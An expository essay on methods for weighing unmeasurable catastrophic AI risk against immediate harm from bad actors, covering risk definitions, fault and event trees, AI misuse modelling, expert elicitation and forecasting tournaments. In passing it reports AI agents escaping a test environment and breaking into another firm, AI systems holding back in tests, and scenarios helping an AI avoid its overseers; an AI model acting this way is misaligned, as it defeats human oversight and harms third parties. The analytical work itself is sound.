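# Weighing catastrophic risks that cannot be measured against immediate harm from bad actors: methods and arguments

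## What is being weighed, and the terms needed

A government agency that protects the public from harmful uses of technology has a fixed budget. It can strengthen defences against fraud and hacking, which criminals now carry out with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), or it can prepare for a catastrophe that has never occurred, such as an epidemic started with an engineered germ or the escape of an AI system from human control. The agency has records of complaints, losses and intrusions for fraud and hacking, but only arguments, laboratory tests and expert opinion for the catastrophe. Engineers, economists and philosophers have studied such comparisons for about a century, mostly for other dangers (reactor accidents, terrorism, a warming climate), and they still disagree about how far the lack of a record should reduce the weight given to a danger.

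Britain faced a version of the choice in October 2026. Its plan for AI put £70 million into a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, £60 million into a National Cyber Shield, £120 million into the AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, and £165 million into defence against biological threats, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The money cannot be divided cleanly between catastrophic risks and immediate harm. The Cabinet Office's press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published twelve days earlier, covered both pilot projects that had helped find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government computers and preparations for incidents in which autonomous AI systems evade human oversight.

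### Risk as a set of scenarios

In ordinary speech "risk" can mean a danger, the chance of it, or the damage it would do. The definition most used in safety engineering comes from two American risk analysts who worked on nuclear power. A risk analysis, wrote Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible course of events gets one line in a table, with a scenario s, a probability p and a measure of damage x. The risk is the whole table:

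R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They distinguished risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is very risky in a rowboat but only slightly risky in a liner. The difference comes from safeguards, which the agency can buy.

An example with invented numbers shows why Kaplan and Garrick wanted the whole table. An analyst lists three accidents, at most one of which can happen in any year. One would kill 10 people and has a 5% chance each year, another would kill 100 and has a 1% chance, and the worst would kill 10,000 and has a 0.1% chance. The yearly chance of at least 10,000 deaths is then 0.1%, of at least 100 deaths 1.1%, and of at least 10 deaths 6.1%. Plotting these chances against the number of deaths gives the risk curve. The far end of the curve, where losses are extreme and chances are small, is the tail, and the risk there is called tail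 risk.

The analyst can also reduce the table to its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Here that is 0.5 + 1 + 10, or 11.5 deaths a year. A town that loses eleven or twelve people to the same cause every year has about the same expected value but a quite different problem. For this reason Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, and preferred to say probability *and* consequence.

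The example also shows that the probability that matters most to the total can be the one with the least evidence behind it. Of the 11.5 expected deaths, 10 come from the accident, which probably nobody has seen. If its true chance is one in ten thousand, the total falls to 2.5. If it is one in a hundred, the total rises to 101.5.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Sixty years before Kaplan and Garrick, the economist Frank Knight used "risk" more narrowly. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) limited the word to cases in which people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as an insurer does with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they don't know this, usually because the situation is more or less unique and nobody can assemble a group of similar cases and count the outcomes.

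Fraud comes close to being a risk in Knight's sense. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Many victims presumably never complain, but forecasts can be compared with the next year's complaints. A first AI catastrophe does not belong to a group of similar cases, so it is not a risk in Knight's sense. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it is a risk whose probability, p, is very hard to estimate. Engineering students still learn these terms from textbooks such as TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*.

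Kaplan and Garrick thought an analyst may assign a probability even when data are scarce. They distinguished frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, which they took to be a degree of confidence. To define the scale, they imagined a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less. On this view, probability is the tool for handling a shortage of data.

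Knight was closer to this position than his distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty suggests. He granted that a person facing a single case turns an opinion into odds and treats them like any others, so whether the uncertainty can be measured makes no practical difference to an isolated decision. But he thought sensible people rarely regard a case as isolated, because good and bad luck tend to even out over many decisions. He made an exception for decisions that put a whole fortune, or a life, at stake. Some catastrophes would put a society in that position, because it would have no later decisions through which to recover the loss.

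A probability alone does not show how much evidence supports it. A figure of 5% may rest on thirty years of records or on an afternoon's thought. Risk analysts therefore distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the two with a six-sided die of which an observer has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The uncertainty about how the die will land is aleatory, while the uncertainty about what the other three faces show is epistemic. The die could have one to four stars, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Looking at the other faces would settle the number of stars, but the roll would still be random.

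Lohn, who works on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, considers cyber intrusions closer to rolls of an ordinary die, where the odds are known. Intrusions are common enough for statistics, though much about attackers' motives and new methods remains unknown. Existential risk from AI is the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Uncertainty about this risk comes mostly from ignorance, which experiments can only partly reduce. In one study that Lohn cites, AI models favoured tactical nuclear strikes in 95% of simulations. This is a sound measure of what happened in the simulations, but it doesn't show how a real crisis would unfold or how far human commanders would defer to the AI.

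An analysis can also leave out an outcome that nobody thought of. The list of ways the world might be that an analysis takes into account is its state space. The observer of the die, for example, assumes six faces and a flat table, and such assumptions can be wrong. Knight made room for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement, and Kaplan and Garrick added a line for "other" scenarios to their table. Analysts face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the list of outcomes, as is the case in most discussion of AI catastrophe.

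### Three questions behind "immediate versus catastrophic"

A harm can be both immediate and catastrophic. It is immediate if it is already happening or people expect it within a few years, and catastrophic if it is national or global in scale, such as millions of deaths. The two words sound like opposites because people often describe the agency's choice as one between immediate harm and catastrophic risk, and they use that contrast to combine three questions: how soon the harm comes, how well anyone can measure it, and whether a person intends it.

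Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found a similar confusion in research on AI and society, where people were usually sorted into a "near-term" and a "long-term" camp. They separated four questions that the labels mixed: whether the AI systems exist now or are much more advanced, whether the effects are immediate or far off, how certain the effects are, and how extreme they are. One writer they examined defined "near-term" by when a problem arises and "long-term" by what the technology can do, which leaves no clear place for present-day systems with lasting effects, such as a slow change in what people expect of privacy.

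The agency's choice also depends on intent, which is not among their four dimensions. A bad actor is a person, group or state that sets out to cause harm, and misuse is a bad actor's use of a technology to do so. Some recent classifications of AI risk treat intent as a separate factor. *Astra* (2026) separates intentional harm, such as a state's disinformation campaign, from unintentional harm, such as a healthcare chatbot spreading false information because of poor data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates harmful human use from misaligned AI, organisational failure and competitive pressure, because their causes and the safeguards they require may differ.

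However, intent does not reliably indicate the other two answers. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed testing environment, and about 700 AI agents then hacked into another firm, Hugging Face, as they tried to complete the test, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for the test, but nobody had set out to attack Hugging Face, so a familiar type of immediate harm, a break-in, occurred without a bad actor.

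| Example | How soon? | How well measured? | Does a person intend it? | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with cloned voices or fake profiles | Now | Partly, through complaints and reported losses | Yes | Many separate losses |
| Crashes of self-driving cars | Now | Fairly well, through crash reports | No | A few people at a time |
| Release of a germ that AI helped to design | Possibly within a few years | Hardly: no such epidemic to count | Yes | Catastrophic, perhaps existential |
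| An AI system that escapes control and takes over vital infrastructure | Disputed | Hardly: only small or simulated precedents | No | Catastrophic, perhaps existential |
| Impact of a large asteroid | Any year, though probably far off | Fairly well, from craters and surveys of the sky | No | Catastrophic, perhaps existential |

The engineered germ fits the usual contrast least well. It is the work of a bad actor and may be close, but the agency cannot look up how often it happens, any more than it can for a runaway AI system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) covers both catastrophic misuse (by cyberattack or by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) and loss of control over AI. It reports that writers on catastrophic AI risk have become good at describing scenarios but have few methods for assigning them probabilities or ranking them.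 Someone who wants the agency to "deal with bad actors first" may therefore mean the fraudster, whose harm the agency can partly count, or the maker of the germ, whose harm it cannot. The asteroid shows that a disaster can be enormous and remote and still have a usable estimate.

The dispute is ongoing in late 2026. In September, heads of the leading AI companies issued grave public warnings of an AI catastrophe, and analysts interviewed by ABC News disagreed sharply about how likely one is. The journalist Carl Franzen responded that he worried more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others, a category that ranges from petty crime to mass murder (Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). In an interview with Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, the business professor Ethan Mollick complained that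 existential risk was "stealing all the attention", though he meant mainly from jobs rather than crime. Governments are meanwhile committing money, as the British figures show.

### Estimating, describing the uncertainty, deciding

To help the agency, an analysis needs three steps. First, the analyst estimates the risks by listing scenarios and giving each a likelihood and a consequence. Second, the analyst describes the uncertainty, meaning how much evidence supports the estimates and what the list might be missing. The third step is the decision, which requires a rule for setting a budget based on the estimates and their uncertainty. People who disagree about catastrophic risk often don't notice that they are disagreeing about different steps.

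Lohn gives a case in which the step is hard to identify. In one study, forecasters worried about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.25, and sceptics put it at 0.001. Lohn points out that the two groups could in principle find the evidence for catastrophe equally strong and differ only over the evidence against it and how much remains unknown. The reasons they gave suggest that they disagreed about more than this. The worried group was impressed by cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to come slowly. The worried group was also more willing to trust long chains of theoretical argument, so the two groups differed over what counts as evidence, which the probabilities alone do not show.

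Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a clearer mismatch. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Two defenders of Bostrom replied that his argument never assumed they would come soon. Etzioni had disputed an estimate of timing, but Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the real disagreement as being about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem already. That is mostly a disagreement about the decision. Whether people alive today have a stronger claim to help than people who will live later is also mostly a question about the decision, and two analysts can disagree on it even if they agree on every number.

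Kaplan and Garrick argued that risk analysis exists to serve a decision, so whether a risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives and what each one costs. Money that makes one installation safer might reduce risk far more if spent on road safety or drinking water. The agency therefore needs to know how much of each risk the next million pounds would remove, not just which of the two dangers is larger.

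## Building a probability from scenarios

An accident that has never happened may be made up of failures that are already on record. In the early 1970s no American nuclear power station had contaminated a town, but pumps had failed to start and valves had stuck often enough for engineers to know roughly how common such faults were. If an accident can happen only when several faults coincide, an analyst can estimate the probability of each fault and combine the results. Engineers use two kinds of diagram for this, the fault tree and the event tree.

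### Fault trees and event trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes an unwanted event at the top, such as "no emergency cooling water reaches the reactor", and works backwards to its causes. Where causes must all occur together, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone. To calculate its probability, the analyst multiplies the chances that each cause does not occur and subtracts the product from one.

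Suppose a plant has two emergency cooling pumps, either of which can do the job, and one valve that both need. In this invented example, each pump fails to start 2% of the time, so both fail 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the time. The valve sticks shut 0.0006 of the time. The chance of losing cooling is then 1 − (1 − 0.0004)(1 − 0.0006), or almost exactly one in a thousand.

Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities assumes that the pumps fail independently. If both draw on the same electricity supply, losing it would stop both pumps, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the supply fails one time in 200, the chance of losing cooling rises to about six in a thousand. An analyst who overlooked the supply would get an answer six times too low, even with correct arithmetic.

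An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and splits wherever a safety system either works or fails. Each path through the tree is one scenario, and its probability is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probabilities along the branches. Many of the branch probabilities come from fault trees. Each one depends on what happened earlier in the path. For example, the analyst needs the probability that the containment building holds after the core has melted, which may be much lower than on an ordinary day.

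In the example, a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation. Emergency cooling then fails one time in 1,000, the containment building fails in one in 20 of those cases, and the wind blows towards the nearest town a fifth of the time.

| Path after the pipe bursts | Calculation | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 0.001 × 0.999 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.95 | About 1 in 1 million |
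| Containment fails, wind blows away from the town | 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.8 | 1 in 25 million |
| Containment fails, wind blows towards the town | 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 1 in 100 million |

Errors multiply along the branches too. Suppose the engineers know the probability for the wind accurately from weather records, but know the other three numbers only to within a factor of ten either way. The chance of contaminating the town in a given year could then be anywhere from one in 100 billion, if all three are as low as possible, to one in 100,000, a million times greater, if all three are as high as possible.

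All three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each estimate has a 90% chance of being within the factor of ten, the 90% range for the final answer runs from about one in 5.4 billion to one in 1.9 million, still a spread of nearly 3,000. If one optimistic engineer supplied all three numbers, the errors will not cancel and the wider range is more accurate. The average over the range is also more than fifteen times the central estimate of one in 100 million, because the high values lie much further from the centre than the low ones. Someone who reads only the central figures in the table will therefore underestimate the expected harm.

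### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated that each reactor had about a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year. They said their accident probabilities could be too high or too low by about a factor of five.

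The commission later asked outside scientists led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. They reported in 1978 that the method was sound and deserved wider use. But they could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and they thought the error bounds were greatly understated. Their reasons included thin data and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures and operators' behavior in an emergency. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

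Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. American plants had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then, so the study's central estimate implied a chance of a few per cent at most that any core would have melted. One accident cannot refute a probability, but this one fits the reviewers' wide bounds better than the original ones. Rasmussen's team had done better at ranking the dangers than at measuring them, since the study had identified small leaks and human error as large sources of risk when regulators were mostly concerned that a large pipe would burst.

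*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five industries that use such calculations: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine estimated probabilities with deterministic requirements, which oblige a system to meet exact criteria in specified scenarios. AI developers find it hard to guarantee that their systems will meet such criteria, because they train the systems on data instead of designing each component, and cannot fully explain how they work.

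### From reactors to AI misuse

Most AI developers test their systems for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a system passes a set threshold. Touzet and colleagues object that a test score measures a source of risk but leaves out who would use the ability, against whom, and with what result. The score should be one input to a risk model.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out how to build such a model. For misuse, they break the risk into four factors:

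expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI lets each group make fifteen attempts a year and raises the success rate to 3%, these two modest changes increase the expected harm to $45 million. The uplift from AI, measured as damage, is the additional $25 million a year.

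The first input is a set of threat scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, established classifications gave 560 possible combinations, and the researchers discarded the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems. They then split each remaining attack into steps, as in a fault tree, and estimated every number for an attacker without AI, using incident reports and past cases where they could.

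Next, experts consider a hacking exercise from a test and suppose that it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve. They then estimate a range for how often an attacker using that system would succeed at a given step. Repeating this for increasingly difficult exercises links test scores to probabilities, so a new system's score can be used to update the risk estimate. Finally, a computer draws random values from the experts' ranges, thousands of times if needed, and calculates the harm for each draw. The results show how likely different amounts of yearly damage are, such as a 10% chance of more than $1 billion.

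The ranges are wide even for ordinary crime. In one of Murray and colleagues' scenarios, a gang attacks a small or medium-sized business with ransomware, software that locks up files until the victim pays. The researchers' best guess was that the gang had a 50% chance of running its code on the victim's machines, with a range from 20% to 90%. They put the chance of gaining an administrator's powers at 70% (25% to 90%) and the chance of collecting files worth stealing at 90% (75% to 95%). Multiplying the best guesses gives about 32%, while multiplying the low ends gives about 4% and the high ends about 77%. These are only three of the attack's steps, and the researchers warned that the source material for each was weak.

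Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated that the AI systems of the time raised the risk in seven of them, and that a system able to solve every task in the chosen tests would raise it significantly further. The increase came mostly from more attempts in some scenarios, and from more successful or more damaging attempts in others. The researchers advised against using the exact numbers for decisions, and published them partly so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements.

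That result is modest, given that cybercrime is the area where the method has the most evidence to use. Victims, investigators and years of incident reports provide a baseline for the calculation. There is no earlier level of risk to add to for AI systems escaping human control. The method may also miss the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues ask experts about the average attack, so the ranges show uncertainty about that average, not how much attacks vary. Murray and colleagues expect the estimated total to be too low where a few extreme events cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately.

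### What the workshop left open

Jackson and colleagues (2026) reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. One difficulty is that any practical set of scenarios covers only some of the things a general-purpose AI system can do. A reactor has a known set of parts, and engineers can list most of the ways they fail, but an AI system can do many things its makers never listed. Many current models therefore give something like a lower bound on the risk. An agency can use a lower bound to find the weakest step in a known attack, but not to certify that a system is safe.

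Dependence between parameters is also an unsolved problem. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most models treat all their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If a system performs below its real ability in tests, because the testers did not draw that ability out or because the system held back, this lowers the estimates in every scenario at once. Adding detail makes the problem worse, since each new branch requires another number from the same limited evidence.

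The models mostly describe a single point in time, whereas attackers and defenders adapt to each other. The baseline is also becoming harder to establish. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, analysts will have fewer attacks made without AI to compare with those that use it.

The hardest problem is checking the resulting probability. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but there are no such records for a catastrophe that has not happened, and the model is meant to help prevent the event that would test it. The workshop's participants suggested checking parts of the model instead. For example, researchers can give some novices an AI system for one stage of an attack, withhold it from others, and compare the difference in their results with the model's estimate for that stage.

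They also favoured running several models side by side. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage but still rank the defences in the same order by how much damage each would prevent, and that ranking may be enough to divide a budget. I would be less reassured by matching rankings if both models used the same scenarios and experts, since the match could then come from a shared mistake.

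### Adding scenarios nobody has listed

Trees include only the scenarios that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standing procedure for thinking of more. It sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing a scenario down moves it from the third group to the second, and the procedure is meant to do this before the event happens.

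Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write a detailed story of one catastrophe and give it to underwriters, who assess risks for insurers. The underwriters would estimate how often such an event would occur and what it would cost. The agency would add their figures to those for observed events, publish the story and the new total, and begin another story. A US government programme for terrorism insurance already does part of this. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at eleven o'clock on a Tuesday morning, but not the likelihood of such an attack. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask for the likelihood, which is harder to estimate than the losses.

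The scenario writers and the underwriters work separately because a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. One exaggerated estimate might push the total high enough for a regulator to delay or ban a technology. Underwriters who had no part in the writing can read the story sceptically and give it a very low frequency. This protects the total only if they mark down the most extreme stories. If they share the writers' anxiety, the total will still be exaggerated.

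To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues borrow a model from insurance, in which the total loss is the sum of a random number of events, each of random size:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here X(t) is the total loss after t years, N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that time, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ per year, regardless of how long it has been since the last one, and each causes an average loss of ξ. The expected loss over t years is λ × ξ × t.

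Suppose the underwriters expect an event once in 50 years, with an average cost of $10 billion and a standard deviation of $20 billion. The expected loss is $200 million a year. But nothing happens in 98% of years, and the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $3.2 billion, sixteen times the average. A reserve of $200 million would be unnecessary in nearly every year and probably far too small when the event happened.

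The model also estimates the expected loss that an analyst omits by not speculating. If the analyst would have noticed the scenario anyway with probability π, this loss is (1 − π) × λ × ξ, or $150 million a year when π is one in four. The figure supports speculation less strongly than it appears to, because it measures the analyst's shortfall against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true expected loss. It also assumes that the underwriters' errors in judging losses average out to zero, and no event has occurred that could test this assumption.

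Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Real attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new technique. Writers may keep returning to familiar or dramatic stories. Published scenarios could help an attacker, or help an AI system avoid the behaviour its overseers have prepared for. Analysts will fail to imagine some events no matter how many rounds they run, and the extra rounds may make them more confident that they have covered everything.

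### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Even a complete list of scenarios can produce a wrong answer if the reasoning contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is only the risk on the condition that the argument behind it holds. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

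where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk in that case is one in a thousand. The first term is just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

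A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. They distinguish errors of theory, modelling and calculation. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, even though they understood the theory well and knew that the stakes were high.

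The paper's main example is the safety of particle colliders. Physicists had calculated that the chance of a collider at Brookhaven in New York State producing a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion a year. Their argument took about 30 steps, and an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, and nobody would be alive to observe it if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion, so the flaw had not hidden a danger.

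The formula depends heavily on P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, which is also the number people know least about. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall risk in the first example is only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about an argument can generally lower a risk as easily as raise it, but a risk calculated to be close to zero has almost no room to fall. They recommend adding independent arguments, so that a catastrophe would require all of them to fail. A later study of black holes that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might produce used three arguments: such black holes would decay, stable ones would probably not shed their electric charge, and dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

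The correction is largest for dangers like these, where the calculated probability is tiny. Estimates of catastrophe from AI are often much higher, and doubt about the argument can then move them either way. For example, if a model puts the risk at 5% but has a 20% chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case could be anything from zero to 20%, then the overall risk is between 4% and 8%. Narrowing that range requires an estimate, made without the model, of how dangerous AI would be if the model were wrong.

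## Asking experts for a probability

An agency that has no records of a catastrophe and does not fully trust its models can still ask experts. When analysts do this carefully, they call it structured elicitation. They word each question so that all the experts interpret it the same way, collect the answers separately, let the experts see one another's reasons, and combine the final answers by a rule chosen beforehand. These choices can affect the result as much as the experts' knowledge does.

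### Wording the question

Questions put to experts should specify an event, a size and a date, such as whether AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, so that someone can later check the answers. Nobody could check an answer to "How dangerous is AI?" The question should also state what precautions the expert is to assume. If an expert puts the chance at 0.1% because they expect governments to spend heavily on prevention, that estimate is not a reason to spend less.

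Estimates also depend on the format in which people are asked to give them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions about large risks, asked 912 college graduates for percentages. Their median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to one in 15 million for all causes and one in 30 million for AI, according to a passage quoted in titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The AI median fell by a factor of 600,000.

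The most likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. The lightning example suggests tiny fractions, while a request for a percentage suggests a number between 1 and 100. At least one of the two formats led people to answers that were off by several orders of magnitude, but it is unclear from the survey which one. Experts who work with small probabilities may be less affected than the public, but they are unlikely to be immune.

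People can also go wrong by being too modest to give a low probability. The blogger titotal imagines a man who knows little about volcanoes and therefore thinks it overconfident to put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years below 5%. That figure is about 700 times the scientific estimate of about one in 14,000.

### Revising and weighting the answers

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts learn from each other without deferring to the most senior person. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers then show everyone the range of answers and the reasons, without names, and each expert may revise their answer. After two or three rounds, some of the differences caused by misreading the question should have disappeared. Experts may also have moved towards the middle because they feel more comfortable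 there, and the final figures can't be used to tell these two causes of agreement apart.

A Delphi panel usually gives every member equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, proposed weighting experts by how well they do on "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, and should believe that the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the low one and a 5% chance of lying above the high one. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the truth about 18 times. The calibration score C is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss this pattern by as much as the actual expert did. A second score, I, rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can do well by answering "between zero and a billion". The weight is

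w = C × I if C is above a chosen cut-off, and zero otherwise

and the analyst rescales the weights so that they add up to one. An expert whose ranges caught the truth only ten times out of 20 would get practically no say.

Analysts have used Cooke's method for reactor accidents and volcanic eruptions, where they can find seed questions close to the real one. For an AI catastrophe, the closest available questions are about AI progress over the next few years. Researchers can begin to test whether people who answer those questions well are also better at judging the risk of catastrophe.

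### Pooling the answers

Suppose two forecasters remain, one at 0.1% and the other at 25%. The arithmetic mean is 12.55%. Many forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so the two forecasts become odds of about 0.001 and 0.333. The square root of their product is 0.0183, which converts back to a probability of 1.8%. The choice of average changes the answer, and any expected harm calculated from it, by a factor of seven.

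| The two forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 25% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.001% and 25% | 12.5% | 0.18% |
| 0.1% and 50% | 25% | 3.1% |

If two experts give estimates and one is much more sceptical than the other, lowering the sceptic's figure from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand barely changes the arithmetic mean but reduces the geometric mean tenfold. If any member of a panel answers zero, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other answers.

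On ordinary questions that have since resolved, the geometric mean of odds has tended to score better than the arithmetic mean of probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean, using the example of a person who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If one of the experts is correct and each is equally likely to be, the right probability is the arithmetic mean, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The difference can be much larger when the numbers are more extreme. If one mechanic thinks a car's brakes have a 10% chance of failing today and another thinks the chance is one in ten million, few people would drive the car, even though the geometric mean is only about one in 9,500.

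Like the two mechanics, the forecasters at 0.1% and 25% seem to hold rival views of the world, rather than making slightly different estimates from a shared view. That favours using the arithmetic mean to calculate expected harm. But the mean, 12.6%, is a compromise that neither forecaster believes.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The two figures, which appear in Lohn's example of sceptical and worried forecasters, come from a small follow-up to a larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the tournament's first results. The tournament brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in AI, nuclear war, epidemics or climate, and the rest "superforecasters", generalists with excellent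 records on short-term questions. Choosing superforecasters is a crude form of performance weighting, because it selects people whose records pass a threshold instead of weighting each person's forecast by their record.

Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and forecast again. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts to debate and forecast once more, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. On long-run questions, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. They also paid for persuasive arguments.

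The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion did not change either group's estimates much.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the outcomes with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

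| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions across academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

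Earlier forecasts had also been too low. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. By the second year, the machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters still guessed too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The rest of the results only weakly support the conclusion that the superforecasters' 0.38% is also too low. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both overestimated progress in green technology. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. More importantly, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Weighting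 participants by Cooke's method would therefore probably not have clearly raised or lowered the extinction estimate. The test was modest, though, with only a few dozen questions.

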